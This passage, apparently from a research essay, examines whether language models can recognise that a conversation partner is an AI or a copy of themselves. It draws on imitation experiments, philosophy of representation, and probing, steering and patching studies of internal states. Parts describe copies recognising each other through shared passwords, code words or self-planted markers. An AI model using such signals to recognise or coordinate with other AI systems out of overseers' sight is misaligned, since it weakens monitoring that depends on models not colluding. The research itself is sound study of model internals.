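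Opus's reasoning addressed whether a Claude would give such an answer, but it also needed to address how likely an imitator was to give it. A capable model instructed to sound like Claude might well produce the same confession, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Opus came close to this point when it noted that the fit was suspicious, but it reached the opposite verdict.

In another conversation, Gemini asked the questions and Opus was the imitator. Gemini asked whether its partner was really an Anthropic model with instructions to pose as Gemini. Opus gave up the pretence and wrote a haiku that ended "Claude beneath the veil". Gemini had suspected the truth before Opus confessed, so it had inferred something from the earlier answers, but its final verdict came after the confession and required no inference.

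### A shared password

Copies of a program could recognise each other perfectly without relying on style. Suppose every copy has the same password in its settings and asks each partner for it. Only a copy can answer, unless an imitator guesses the password. The researchers use this example to prove that an imitator that fails the ordinary test may pass if it can talk to its target first, because it can then ask for the password.

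This counts as detection because the program's answer depends on what its partner is, although a keyword rule like ELIZA's would be enough to produce that answer. The password is an imperfect test for a copy, because an imitator that has learned it will pass and a real copy with different settings will fail.

Two chatbots may appear to recognise each other in a log if an operator has given them a code word in their instructions. Without a code word, the phrases a model uses often can help identify it, but they are weak evidence because anyone who has read enough of its output can learn to use them.

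### Finding oneself in the mirror

Biologists test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a mark on its body where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal then touches the mark or tries to remove it, it seems to understand that the reflection is its own. An informal online experiment adapted this test to language models, using a game in which the player has to identify its own words.

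On each turn, the player writes one word. The transcript then shows two words, labelled "Source 1" and "Source 2", one of which is the player's. The player keeps the same label throughout the game and has up to 20 turns to say which source it is. It can't look up what it wrote on the previous turn, so it has to work out its label from the words. A good strategy would be to write something it could recognise later, such as its own name. It could also spell out a message over several turns.

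Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning turned on, was nearly perfect when the other source used words that various models had produced outside the game, and it still did very well when those words came from Opus itself. In one game it wrote "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence", "Ephemeral" and "Iridescent", while the other source produced words like "Cascade" and "Velvet". Opus correctly decided that the longer, more ornate words were more like its own, so it recognised its style and did not need to leave itself a sign.

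To remove this clue, the experimenters showed the player's words under both sources, except on the latest one to three turns, where the other source continued in a similar way. Opus then fell to chance. It also did no better than chance against another copy of itself playing the same game. In fewer than 10% of games, it wrote an odd word that might have served as a marker, but this didn't reliably improve its results.

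GPT-5.4 used odd words and symbols much more often, and its reasoning suggested that it meant them as markers, but it then failed to recognise them. In one game it wrote "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the other source wrote "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". GPT-5.4 chose the other source because it decided that rare, showy words were not its usual style, even though the game had given it a reason to write differently. None of the models tried to send itself a message.

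A short program that stored its last word and looked for it on the next turn would beat all of the models. It would identify its own source as soon as the two words differed, and it would need no information about its own style or anything like a concept of itself.

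## What must an internal state do to count as having found something out?

The short program that wins the mirror game and the suspicion counter that Colby's group could have given PARRY both get the right answer for a reason, but many people would hesitate to say that either had found anything out.

Cognitive scientists have a similar problem with animals and people. They often explain a system's success at a task by supposing that something inside it stands for something else, usually outside it (Martínez 2025, *Mental Representation*). Philosophers have long argued about what makes an internal state stand for anything. Their accounts suggest conditions that a state inside program A might have to meet before we can say A has found out that B is an AI.

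### Depending on what B is

Suppose A has a variable called "partner is an AI", which its programmer set to "yes" before the first chat. The value is correct when A talks to B, but it would be "yes" whoever A talked to, so it fails the most basic condition, which is that the state must vary with what the interlocutor is. A program that switches the variable to "yes" after three messages without a typing error would meet this condition, as long as AIs make fewer typing errors than people.

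Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, builds a whole theory on this kind of dependence. If someone reads your future correctly in tea leaves, the leaves carried no information about it unless they somehow depended on what you were going to do, as a barometer depends on the weather. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, while P(s is F, given k alone) < 1

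Here k is what the receiver already knows. In our case, r is the state inside A, and "s is F" means that B is an AI. The second half of the definition excludes any chat in which the operator has reliably told A what B is, because A then already knows whether B is an AI.

The first half is very strict. Dretske imagines drawing a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and argues that you can't know the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. By this standard, a state that is right 94% of the time doesn't carry the information that B is an AI. A text chatbot could hardly ever meet this standard, since a human might have typed any given line. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses a weaker standard, by which one thing carries information about another if it makes the other more probable. A state in A then carries some information whenever its likelihood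 ratio is above 1.

### Being caused by the right evidence

A state can vary with the interlocutor without A having worked anything out. If A reads the account type from the platform's records, its state may be right every time, but A has only looked up the answer. To find out what B is from the conversation, A needs a state that B's messages cause. A counter of repeated sentences in B's messages meets this condition. For a less transparent program, an investigator could test the condition by keeping the account label the same, replacing B's messages with a human's, and seeing whether the state changes.

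She would also want to know which feature of the messages the state responds to. Dretske discusses a child who is learning the word "water". Every sample of water contains oxygen, but the child hasn't learned to recognise oxygen, because the child doesn't respond in the same way to rust or air, which also contain it. Similarly, if all the AIs in A's training wrote tidily and none of the people did, A's state might respond only to tidiness. Testing A with careful human writers and sloppy AIs would show whether it does. If so, A has found out something about B's prose, but not that B is an AI.

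Having the evidence isn't enough either. A program that saves the whole conversation has everything anyone could use to identify B, but it hasn't identified B. For Dretske, recognition starts when a system discards detail, so a computer that only passed on the information it received would have recognised nothing. A child, by contrast, sees birds of many colours and shapes and learns to respond to all of them in the same way. The equivalent in A would be a single state that any of several cues could produce, such as B's flawless punctuation, its replying every day of the week or its repeating the same apology. A rule that looks for "happy to help" falls well short of this, because it responds to only one cue.

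### Lasting, and making a difference

A program that judges only the latest message might set its variable to "yes" after "I don't have weekends" and back to "no" after "ha, fair enough". The "yes" may have been right, but the program has no finding to use later. A program has a lasting finding if it stores its verdict or, as a language model can, works out the same verdict from the full transcript on every turn. If the software drops the oldest messages from a long chat, a stored verdict remains without its evidence, while a recomputed one may disappear.

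How stable the internal state must be is not settled. Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for calling a state in a language model belief-like in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They leave open whether the state must stay stable over time, but suggest that some stability within a single conversation may be a reasonable requirement.

There is more agreement that the state must affect what the system does. Suppose A writes its verdicts to a file that nothing reads. The verdicts could all be accurate while A kept asking other chatbots questions meant for humans, such as how they had slept. A program that stops asking such questions once the variable is "yes" is using its verdict.

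How a state is used may also determine what it is about. In Ruth Millikan's version of this idea, a signal's meaning comes from the conditions under which the response to it succeeds. Shea explains this with the dance that honeybees perform when they return from a source of nectar. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send the other bees 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights helped the colony survive in the past because there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there.

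By this standard, the state that made PARRY ask for a change of topic was about repetition, because asking for a new topic works with any repetitive interviewer, human or not. A's state would be about B being an AI if it led A to do things that work only with AIs, such as asking B to check 10,000 lines within a minute.

Millikan's account requires an identifiable part of the system that receives the signal and acts on it. Shea points out that such a part is hard to find in a brain, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between areas. It may be no easier to find in a language model, where the same activations feed into many later computations. In his own theory, Shea avoids the problem by looking for the information that explains the whole system's success at a task.

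### Being able to be wrong

Dretske defines information so that it can't be false. A state that merely carries information therefore can't be mistaken, though a belief can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the difficulty with Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her thought simply means whatever causes it, it means "a cat or a small fox", and so she is right.

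The usual solution is to say that the state has a function. Blue ink on a map means water, even where the mapmaker has used it for dry land by mistake, because its function is to mark water. Dretske thinks that learning can give an internal state a similar function. If a child who has learned about birds sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child is mistaken because the state that prompted the word developed as a response to birds.

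A bare counter of repeated sentences fails this condition. If a psychiatrist says "Go on" seven times, the counter correctly reaches seven. A programmer could then use chats with known humans and known machines to set the threshold on the count that best separates the two. If the same psychiatrist now triggers a false alarm, the program has made an error, because the threshold was set to tell humans from machines.

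It is less clear where a language model's states would get such a function. Neither pretraining nor post-training is designed to teach a model to tell AIs from humans, though the ability might help with both. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, avoids this problem by choosing a task and asking what the model represents in performing it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general. It also sets no requirement about error, and notes that a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring robust success. For example, an animal that runs from every rustle survives even though it is nearly always wrong about there being a predator.

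### Being able to report it

The ability to report a state is a poor requirement for having found something out. Even a program that displays its counter on request can report its state, while a spam filter that only moves messages between folders sorts mail without reporting anything, and bees find food without explaining themselves. The ability to report does matter for the further claim that we can learn about a system's state by asking it.

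Even then, what A says has to depend on the state, so a canned "I can always tell a bot" is not a report.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Harding applies three of these conditions to language models. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information.

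Harding measures this information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property:

information = uncertainty before seeing the activations − uncertainty after

If half of A's interlocutors are AIs, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether B is one. Suppose a probe of A's activations assigns 90% probability to each verdict and is right nine times out of ten. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about whether B is an AI. But they also carry information about B's spelling, the length of its messages and many other things, and much of this information may not affect A's reply.

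A probe may also identify AIs itself. Activations can preserve nearly everything in a text, so a powerful enough probe could learn to identify AIs from them much as it could from the text alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check for this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to sort words into 45 part-of-speech categories, such as noun or verb. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these categories at random, so "cat" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

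| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. The probe with a hidden layer was very slightly more accurate on the real task than the linear probe, but it could learn random labels almost as well, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

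To adapt this test to chatbots, a researcher could toss a coin for each of A's interlocutors and label all of that interlocutor's chats with the result. If a probe predicts the coin tosses in new chats almost as well as it predicts who is an AI, it may just be recognising individuals.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this method because the random task is unlike natural language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it gets only one random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own type of probe reached 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be wary of a probe, but not enough to reject it.

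A selective probe can still track the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that other researchers had trained to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The original training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

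They therefore say that a belief-like state should be not only accurate but also coherent, so that rewording a statement doesn't change the result, and uniform, so that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Likewise, a probe for AI interlocutors should work on both jokes and tax advice, and if it gives "B is an AI" a high score, it should give "B is a person" a low one.

### Changing the state

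The best way to find out whether a model uses a state is to change the state and watch what the model does. Harding describes one intervention that removes the information about a property from the activations and another that replaces it with different information. Both should leave everything else unchanged.

Suppose that A asks people about their weekend in 60% of chats but asks AIs in only 10%. A researcher finds an internal state that seems to indicate that A is talking to an AI, and she alters it in A's chats with AIs. These invented figures show roughly what she should see.

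| Change to A's activations in chats with AIs | A asks about the weekend, if it uses the state | A asks about the weekend, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Information about the interlocutor removed | about 35% | 10% |
| State set to "human" | 60% | 10% |
| Random change of the same size | about 10% | about 10% |

A probe would give the same reading in both cases, and only the interventions tell them apart.

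When a researcher removes the information from a state, the model's behaviour has to change in the expected way. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses a state that marks the subject as singular, removing that information should move both figures closer to 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has disturbed something else. In the same way, if A starts to write gibberish after the removal, we learn nothing about whether it had recognised B.

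The same method can test whether the state caused an error. Suppose A mistakes a night-shift nurse for an AI and stops asking how she is. If setting the state to "human" makes A ask again, the state caused the error.

In practice, no researcher can hold everything else constant. A state that marks AIs may overlap with one that marks formal writing, so changing one may change both. Harding suggests using further probes to check that other properties have stayed roughly the same. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the behaviour to look for depends on the model's goal. If A has instructions to hide its suspicions, for example, it might use the state to act more naturally with AIs.

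### "I knew from the start that you were an AI"

Suppose A writes on its twentieth turn that it discovered early on that B was an AI. By then the transcript may include B's remark about weekends, three identical apologies and an outright admission. A language model processes all of this before it writes the claim, so A could have made up the early discovery on the spot.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a similar case. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. After several questions the player gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start.

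We can regenerate A's sentence too. If A sometimes writes "I only realised when you mentioned weekends", it has no fixed account of when it found out. This doesn't show that A's claim is false, because B was an AI from the start and its first message may have contained signs of that, whereas the chatbot's object didn't exist until the chatbot named it.

A researcher with the transcript and the model's weights can look for the earlier state by running the model again on the same text. This reproduces the activations at the end of B's first message, apart from tiny rounding differences, whereas nobody can go back to a person's first impression in this way. Nothing B wrote later can affect those activations.

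For A's sentence to be true, those early activations would have to differ across many conversations depending on whether A was talking to an AI or a human, and in this conversation they would have to be clearly on the AI side. Changing them at the time should also alter A's next reply, or the answer A would have given if asked then what B was.

If B's first message was just "Hi", A's claim fails. The same greeting from a human would have produced the same activations, so A could at most have assumed that B was an AI.

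A's claim that it knew "from the start" that B is an AI could be true without being a report of A's early state. To check, the researcher can change that state, leave the later messages as they are, and let A write its twentieth turn again. A should still say that B is an AI, because B's admission is still there, but if the claim was a report, A should be less likely to add "from the start". If A adds the phrase just as often, it would have made the claim whether or not it had known.

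Hidden reasoning would make the claim easier to check. As Shanahan and colleagues note, a chatbot can fix its object in 20 questions by writing it down where the player can't see it. If A wrote "this is probably another model" before its first reply, the text shows when A reached that verdict, and A can later report it by rereading. If the software has since deleted that text, rerunning the visible transcript won't reproduce the activations behind A's first reply, because the reasoning was part of the input, so the researcher would need a saved copy.

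An external memory could preserve the verdict after the early messages had gone, but it matters who wrote the note and when. A note that A made just after B's first message would support its claim to have known from the start, but one from the fifteenth turn would not. If the note came from an earlier chat, A may have known from the start of this one, but it found out during the earlier chat.

### Is the model only playing a character who finds things out?

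Shanahan and colleagues, writing mainly about models before post-training, argue that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. The helpful assistant is only one part such a model can play, because its training data contain a vast stock of other characters and plots that it can draw on as the conversation develops. They conclude that it makes little sense to speak literally of the chatbot's beliefs.

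On this view, A says "you must be a bot too" because the line suits that moment in the scene. Stories are full of characters who see through a disguise, and a model that has learned from them can write the suspicion, the accusation and the claim to have known all along. It can make up each detail as needed, as in 20 questions. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares that game to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the answer forms only as the questions are asked.

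The view can also explain mistakes. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and says that France are the champions. A person who said this would hold a false belief, but they argue that the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking in 2018. Similarly, if A accuses a nurse of being a bot, it could be playing a character who jumps to conclusions.

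Role-play explains a single log very well, but it has more trouble with a model that is right across many conversations. An actor who plays a detective doesn't have to solve the crime, because the playwright has already decided who did it. But if A talks to 100 AIs and 100 people, it has no script that identifies them. If its character accuses most of the AIs and few of the people, something in A must be responding to the difference, even if the role explains why A makes accusations at all.

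Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point, that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal, in reply to the argument that language models can't know anything because they only predict sequences. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, and as a by-product humans track the truth about at least some things. Similarly, a model might track what B is because that helps it write the next line well.

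The strength of the reply depends on the model's record. If A says it is talking to an AI as often when B is a person as when B is an AI, role-play fully explains what A says. A good record shows that A tracks a fact about B, but not that there is a subject within A who believes it. Shanahan and colleagues could accept this, since they take no position on whether a model explicitly represents the characters it plays.

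A further experiment could show whether the tracking belongs only to the character A is playing. The researcher could have A play a trusting character who takes everyone for human, and connect it to both AIs and people. If A's activations still distinguish the AIs from the people while its character chats with both about their childhoods, A is tracking something that its character doesn't know.

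## Do language models hold such a state, and do their answers use it?

Researchers have found states in language models that distinguish AI from human writing, but they have mostly tested finished texts rather than live conversation partners. Laubrock found that probes separated human from AI texts better than the models' own answers did, and intervened in the models to find out where the answers went wrong.

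### Six models and three kinds of German text

Laubrock used three sets of human and AI texts. For the first, students in a psychology course wrote short chat messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote messages on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. He kept the first 25 words of each message and discarded shorter ones, which left 61 human and 239 AI messages. The students never published their messages, so no model can have memorised them. The second set was 103 segments of newspaper articles, written by a local journalist or by GPT-5.4. The third was 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half taken from the books and half written by ChatGPT.

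Each model read a text and then a question asking whether a human had written it or an AI had generated it. Laubrock did not have the model write out an answer. He compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

preference = log P("AI") − log P("human")

He then calculated how often an AI text received a higher preference than a human text, over all possible pairs, and converted this share into a sensitivity:

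d′ = √2 × z(share of pairs in the right order)

The table shows d′ before and after post-training, with the same prompt for both versions of a model.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
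| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

A d′ of −0.81 means that Gemma 3 12B gave the AI message the higher preference in only about 28% of pairs. A general leaning towards "human" can't explain this. The models' one-word answers would have hidden the reversal, because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model, version and collection, the model favoured the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

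Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average drop was 0.29 when two more prompt wordings were included, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording. The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released intermediate versions, so Laubrock could see when the drop happened. On the textbook summaries, it happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example dialogues.

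### What the probes found

Laubrock trained a logistic regression probe to predict a text's author from a model's activations. He recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, about two thirds of the way through the layers. He tested the probe only on texts from sources absent from its training data, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. Its accuracy fell to chance when he shuffled the labels.

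A classifier that only counted words matched or beat the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and near-perfect scores on the other two collections. A probe using the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them also reached 1.48 on the chats. The probes may therefore have found only clues in the wording.

The clues to AI authorship also differed between collections. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, it tended to rate human text as more AI-like than AI text, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity would require a single direction in the activations that marks AI authorship in every kind of text, and these models therefore did not have one.

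When judging the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and poor readability as signs of an AI. But the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary, and the students used more long words. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated idea of AI prose as stiff and formal, although his data can't test this. When he put 16 correctly labelled examples before each text, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases on the chats. So part of the problem was a wrong idea of what AI writing looks like, which examples could correct.

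Most post-trained models also overreacted when the prompt raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. An ideal judge would add 2.77 (the natural logarithm of 16) to each preference. The models added between 0.18 and 1.40 before post-training, and five of the six added between 3.67 and 10.93 afterwards. The largest increase was in Gemma 3 12B, which multiplied the odds of "AI" by more than 50,000 instead of 16. Some of the overreaction occurred because post-trained models had more extreme preferences in general, and a different wording nearly halved the effect in Gemma 3 4B. Still, if an operator tells a chatbot that most of its visitors are bots, that sentence could easily outweigh anything a visitor types.

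### Two models that missed their own messages

In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge whether an AI had written each of the chat messages. The four included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so these two were partly judging their own work. Across five versions of the prompt, no model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI-written. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages, and Opus at most 14% of its own.

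Opus's confidence ratings put an AI message and a human message in the right order in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt (a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.8). GPT-5.4's ratings did so in 53% to 73% of pairs. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini usually ranked the messages in reverse, getting only 20% to 34% of pairs right. Opus could therefore distinguish the messages fairly well, but it was so biased towards answering "human" that someone reading its verdicts in a chat log would think it couldn't recognise AI writing at all.

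The six models whose internals Laubrock examined have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. He notes that the reversed rankings might be weaker or absent in larger models. The pilot and GPT-5's success at choosing between a human and an AI answer both support this possibility.

### Steering

A probe can find information that the answer never uses, so Laubrock changed the activations and checked whether the answer changed, a technique called steering. He subtracted a model's average activations for human texts from its average activations for AI texts to get a direction from "human" to "AI". While the model processed a new text, he added a step in this direction to the activations at the last position. If the model used this direction as expected when answering, its preference should have moved towards "AI".

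He tried this in 17 combinations of model, collection and layer, and compared each result with steps in 100 control directions. In six combinations, the authorship direction had a larger effect than almost all of the controls, but the effect was always the opposite of what was expected. In Gemma 3 12B, a step towards the AI chats lowered the odds of "AI" by a factor of about 1,600, though roughly half of the altered activations lay outside the range that real texts produced.

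However, this is weak evidence about the cause. Laubrock measured the direction at the position that produces the answer, in models whose answers already leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. Activations there largely reflect the answer, so shifting them from the average for human texts to the average for AI texts was bound to move the answer towards "human". Steering at the text itself or at earlier layers would have been an independent test, but he did not run one.

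### Model stitching

Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and keeps the same architecture, so a researcher can join the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching. The lower layers process the prompt and pass their activations unchanged to the upper layers. If fine-tuning had only changed how a model turns its conclusion into a word, the upper layers should determine the combined model's answer.

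Laubrock found the opposite on the textbook summaries. Apertus, which has 32 layers, scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after. It scored 0.59 with its first 8 layers from before fine-tuning and the other 24 from after, and −0.50 with its first 8 from after and the other 24 from before. Taking the first 16 layers from the earlier version was enough to undo the damage in OLMo 2. The weights responsible for the change were therefore in the lower layers.

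The two Apertus hybrids scored outside the range of the versions they came from, so stitching itself can affect scores. When Laubrock stitched the same models and had them judge whether factual statements were true, the hybrids scored close to the originals. But the models were much better at that task, and small disturbances matter more when performance is near chance.

### Activation patching

Stitching exchanges whole layers, but activation patching can exchange only the activations at particular words of the prompt. Laubrock's prompt contains an instruction, the text, the question about the text's author, and the cue to answer, in that order. Information from the text reaches the answer through the positions after the text.

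He ran one version of a model on a prompt and saved its activations after layer 16. He then ran the other version on the same prompt, replaced its activations at the chosen words with the saved ones, and ran the remaining layers. Swapping the activations at the words of the text made almost no difference. Apertus before fine-tuning stayed at 0.43, and the fine-tuned version went from −0.04 to −0.11.

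Exchanging the two versions' activations at the question and the answer cue transferred the whole difference. The earlier version of Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.42, and the fine-tuned version rose from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. So by the middle of the network, the two versions differed much more in the information about the text held at the question and answer cue than in the activations at the text itself.

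In Apertus, the activations at the text carried part of the change up to about layer 12, but in OLMo 2 they carried none of it at any layer. Fine-tuning may therefore change how a model represents a text as well as how its answer uses that representation.

This change may be weak evidence of how a chatbot reacts to its partner in ordinary conversation, which contains no such question or answer cue.

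### Two thousand labelled examples

Post-training can improve answers as well as worsen them. Laubrock ran the same kind of analysis on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before fine-tuning, a probe could tell true from false perfectly in Apertus, but the model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. Fine-tuning raised this to the maximum of 4.54. OLMo 2 also improved, and its fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true. Laubrock searched that data and a sample of Apertus's fine-tuning data for requests to judge whether an AI had written a text, and found none.

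To test whether the training examples set the direction of the answers, he fine-tuned OLMo 2 himself. He trained every version on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Most versions also received 1,994 short examples that judged whether a German news text was written by a journalist or an AI. These labels were correct in one version, marked the more formal texts as AI-written in another, and were random in a third. Another version was trained to answer a question about each text's topic instead.

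| Added judgements | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| "Formal means AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Question about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the model excellent at telling AI-written news from human-written news and good at doing the same for textbook summaries, even though the AI texts there came from GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT and the training texts came from other models. On the chats, however, the same training made the model score below chance, and reliably below the version trained on random labels.

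To explain the reversal, Laubrock trained a probe on the original model to recognise AI-written news, before any of this fine-tuning, and applied it to the 300 chats. The probe ranked them in reverse. Message by message, its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models fine-tuned on random labels. Word-counting classifiers trained on the same news correlated at 0.32 with the correct-label models' answers. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to use a signal it already had, even on chats, where that signal was reversed.

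The version with no added judgements did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2 had shown after its official fine-tuning. So although the experiment shows that examples can set the direction of the answers, it doesn't identify which examples caused the decline in the released model. It also gives a reason to be careful with detection results, because the trained model would have looked like a nearly perfect detector of AI writing if it had been tested only on news.

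### A direction for "I wrote this"

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed Llama3-8b-Instruct one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. On four datasets, the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human-written one in 65.8%, 61.0%, 57.2% and 52.3% of comparisons, though the last figure was not clearly above chance. The version of the model without post-training scored about 50% on all four.

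When the model had to choose between two texts of equal length, it could usually tell its own from a human's, but could hardly tell its own from another chat model's. Much of its apparent self-recognition may therefore have been recognition of assistant-like writing, which is closer to recognising that an AI wrote the text than to recognising that Llama did.

To find the state behind the claims, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and averaged the difference in activations between its own texts and the human ones. They then removed the parts that reflected only answering "A" or "Yes" or using words like "I". The remaining direction had its strongest effect around layer 16 of the model's 32. Adding enough of it made the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. For example, the steered model replied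 "I think that I wrote this!" when shown a newspaper passage about election lawsuits.

Removing the direction reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, while its answers on unrelated tasks stayed the same. The model therefore normally uses this state when it claims authorship. But the claims fell whether or not the model had written the text, so the result doesn't show that the state makes them accurate.

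In another test, the researchers added the direction only at the words of the text, not at the position of the answer. The model still changed its verdict, even when it had to pick one of two texts. The state can therefore affect how the model interprets a text, as well as which answer it prefers. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. A friendly person might activate it too, and a chatbot that relied on it would then mistake that person for another AI.

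### Encoded but not reported

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between a model's activations and its answers about its own writing. They asked three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, whether they had written a given answer. Average accuracy was 39% for Qwen and 49% for both Llama and a DeepSeek model. But the models' activations differed between their own answers and those written by humans or other models.

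For each kind of author, the researchers identified the 64 directions that best captured the model's final-layer activations. They assigned a new text to whichever set of directions matched its activations better and pushed the activations towards the corresponding answer. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

These figures measure the researchers' classifier more than the models. The classifier predicted who had written the text, and the push made the model give that answer. Like a successful probe, the result shows only that the activations contained information about the author.

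Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost when a model converts its final activations into probabilities for words. This is doubtful, because the vocabulary has many more words than there are final activations, so the full set of probabilities can preserve nearly all their information. The information disappears when we look only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model could have learned to base its choice between those words on authorship, but apparently it hadn't.

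The question also seemed to affect which differences were clearest. When the researchers asked Qwen whether it had written a text, plots of its activations showed its own texts further from the others, and human and ChatGPT texts closer together. Such plots can exaggerate patterns, but a state that separates a model's own texts from all others may be of little use for telling AIs from people.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's activations distinguish AI writing from human writing, and found that they did for news summaries, even very short ones.

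### Reacting to a text and talking about it

A model can also react to its own writing without making any claim about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read answers by themselves and by other models. The measure, called entropy, is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers every possible next token and p is its probability. It is zero when the model is certain. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was more certain when it read its own answers than when it read those of four other models, and each of the others was likewise most certain about its own. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama's version without post-training did not show it.

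Llama's effect also appeared when its own text was placed in the user's turn, where a second copy's words would normally appear. If two copies of Llama talked to each other, each would probably predict its partner more confidently than it would predict a different model. This difference depends on what the partner is, and would exist even if neither copy mentioned it.

The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was. When they steered this measure downwards, the model became more certain about what came next. But the measure would also be low for any other predictable text, such as a person's recital of a famous speech, so this state is not specific to copies.

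To compare this reaction with a spoken report, G. and Lindsey sometimes wrote the first few words of Llama's answer and asked it afterwards whether someone had done so. For example, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". Llama often detected the interference, apparently by comparing the answer's topic with a choice it had made while reading the question. When they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for "Describe haggis", it stopped reporting the interference. Replacing only the part that tracked surprise made no difference, so the report came from a different mechanism than the change in certainty.

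In Ackerman and Panickssery's results, the model's own texts were usually more predictable to it than human ones, but a text's predictability had almost no relation to whether the model claimed to have written it. This may be because a model has one process that responds to familiar text and another that answers questions about authorship.

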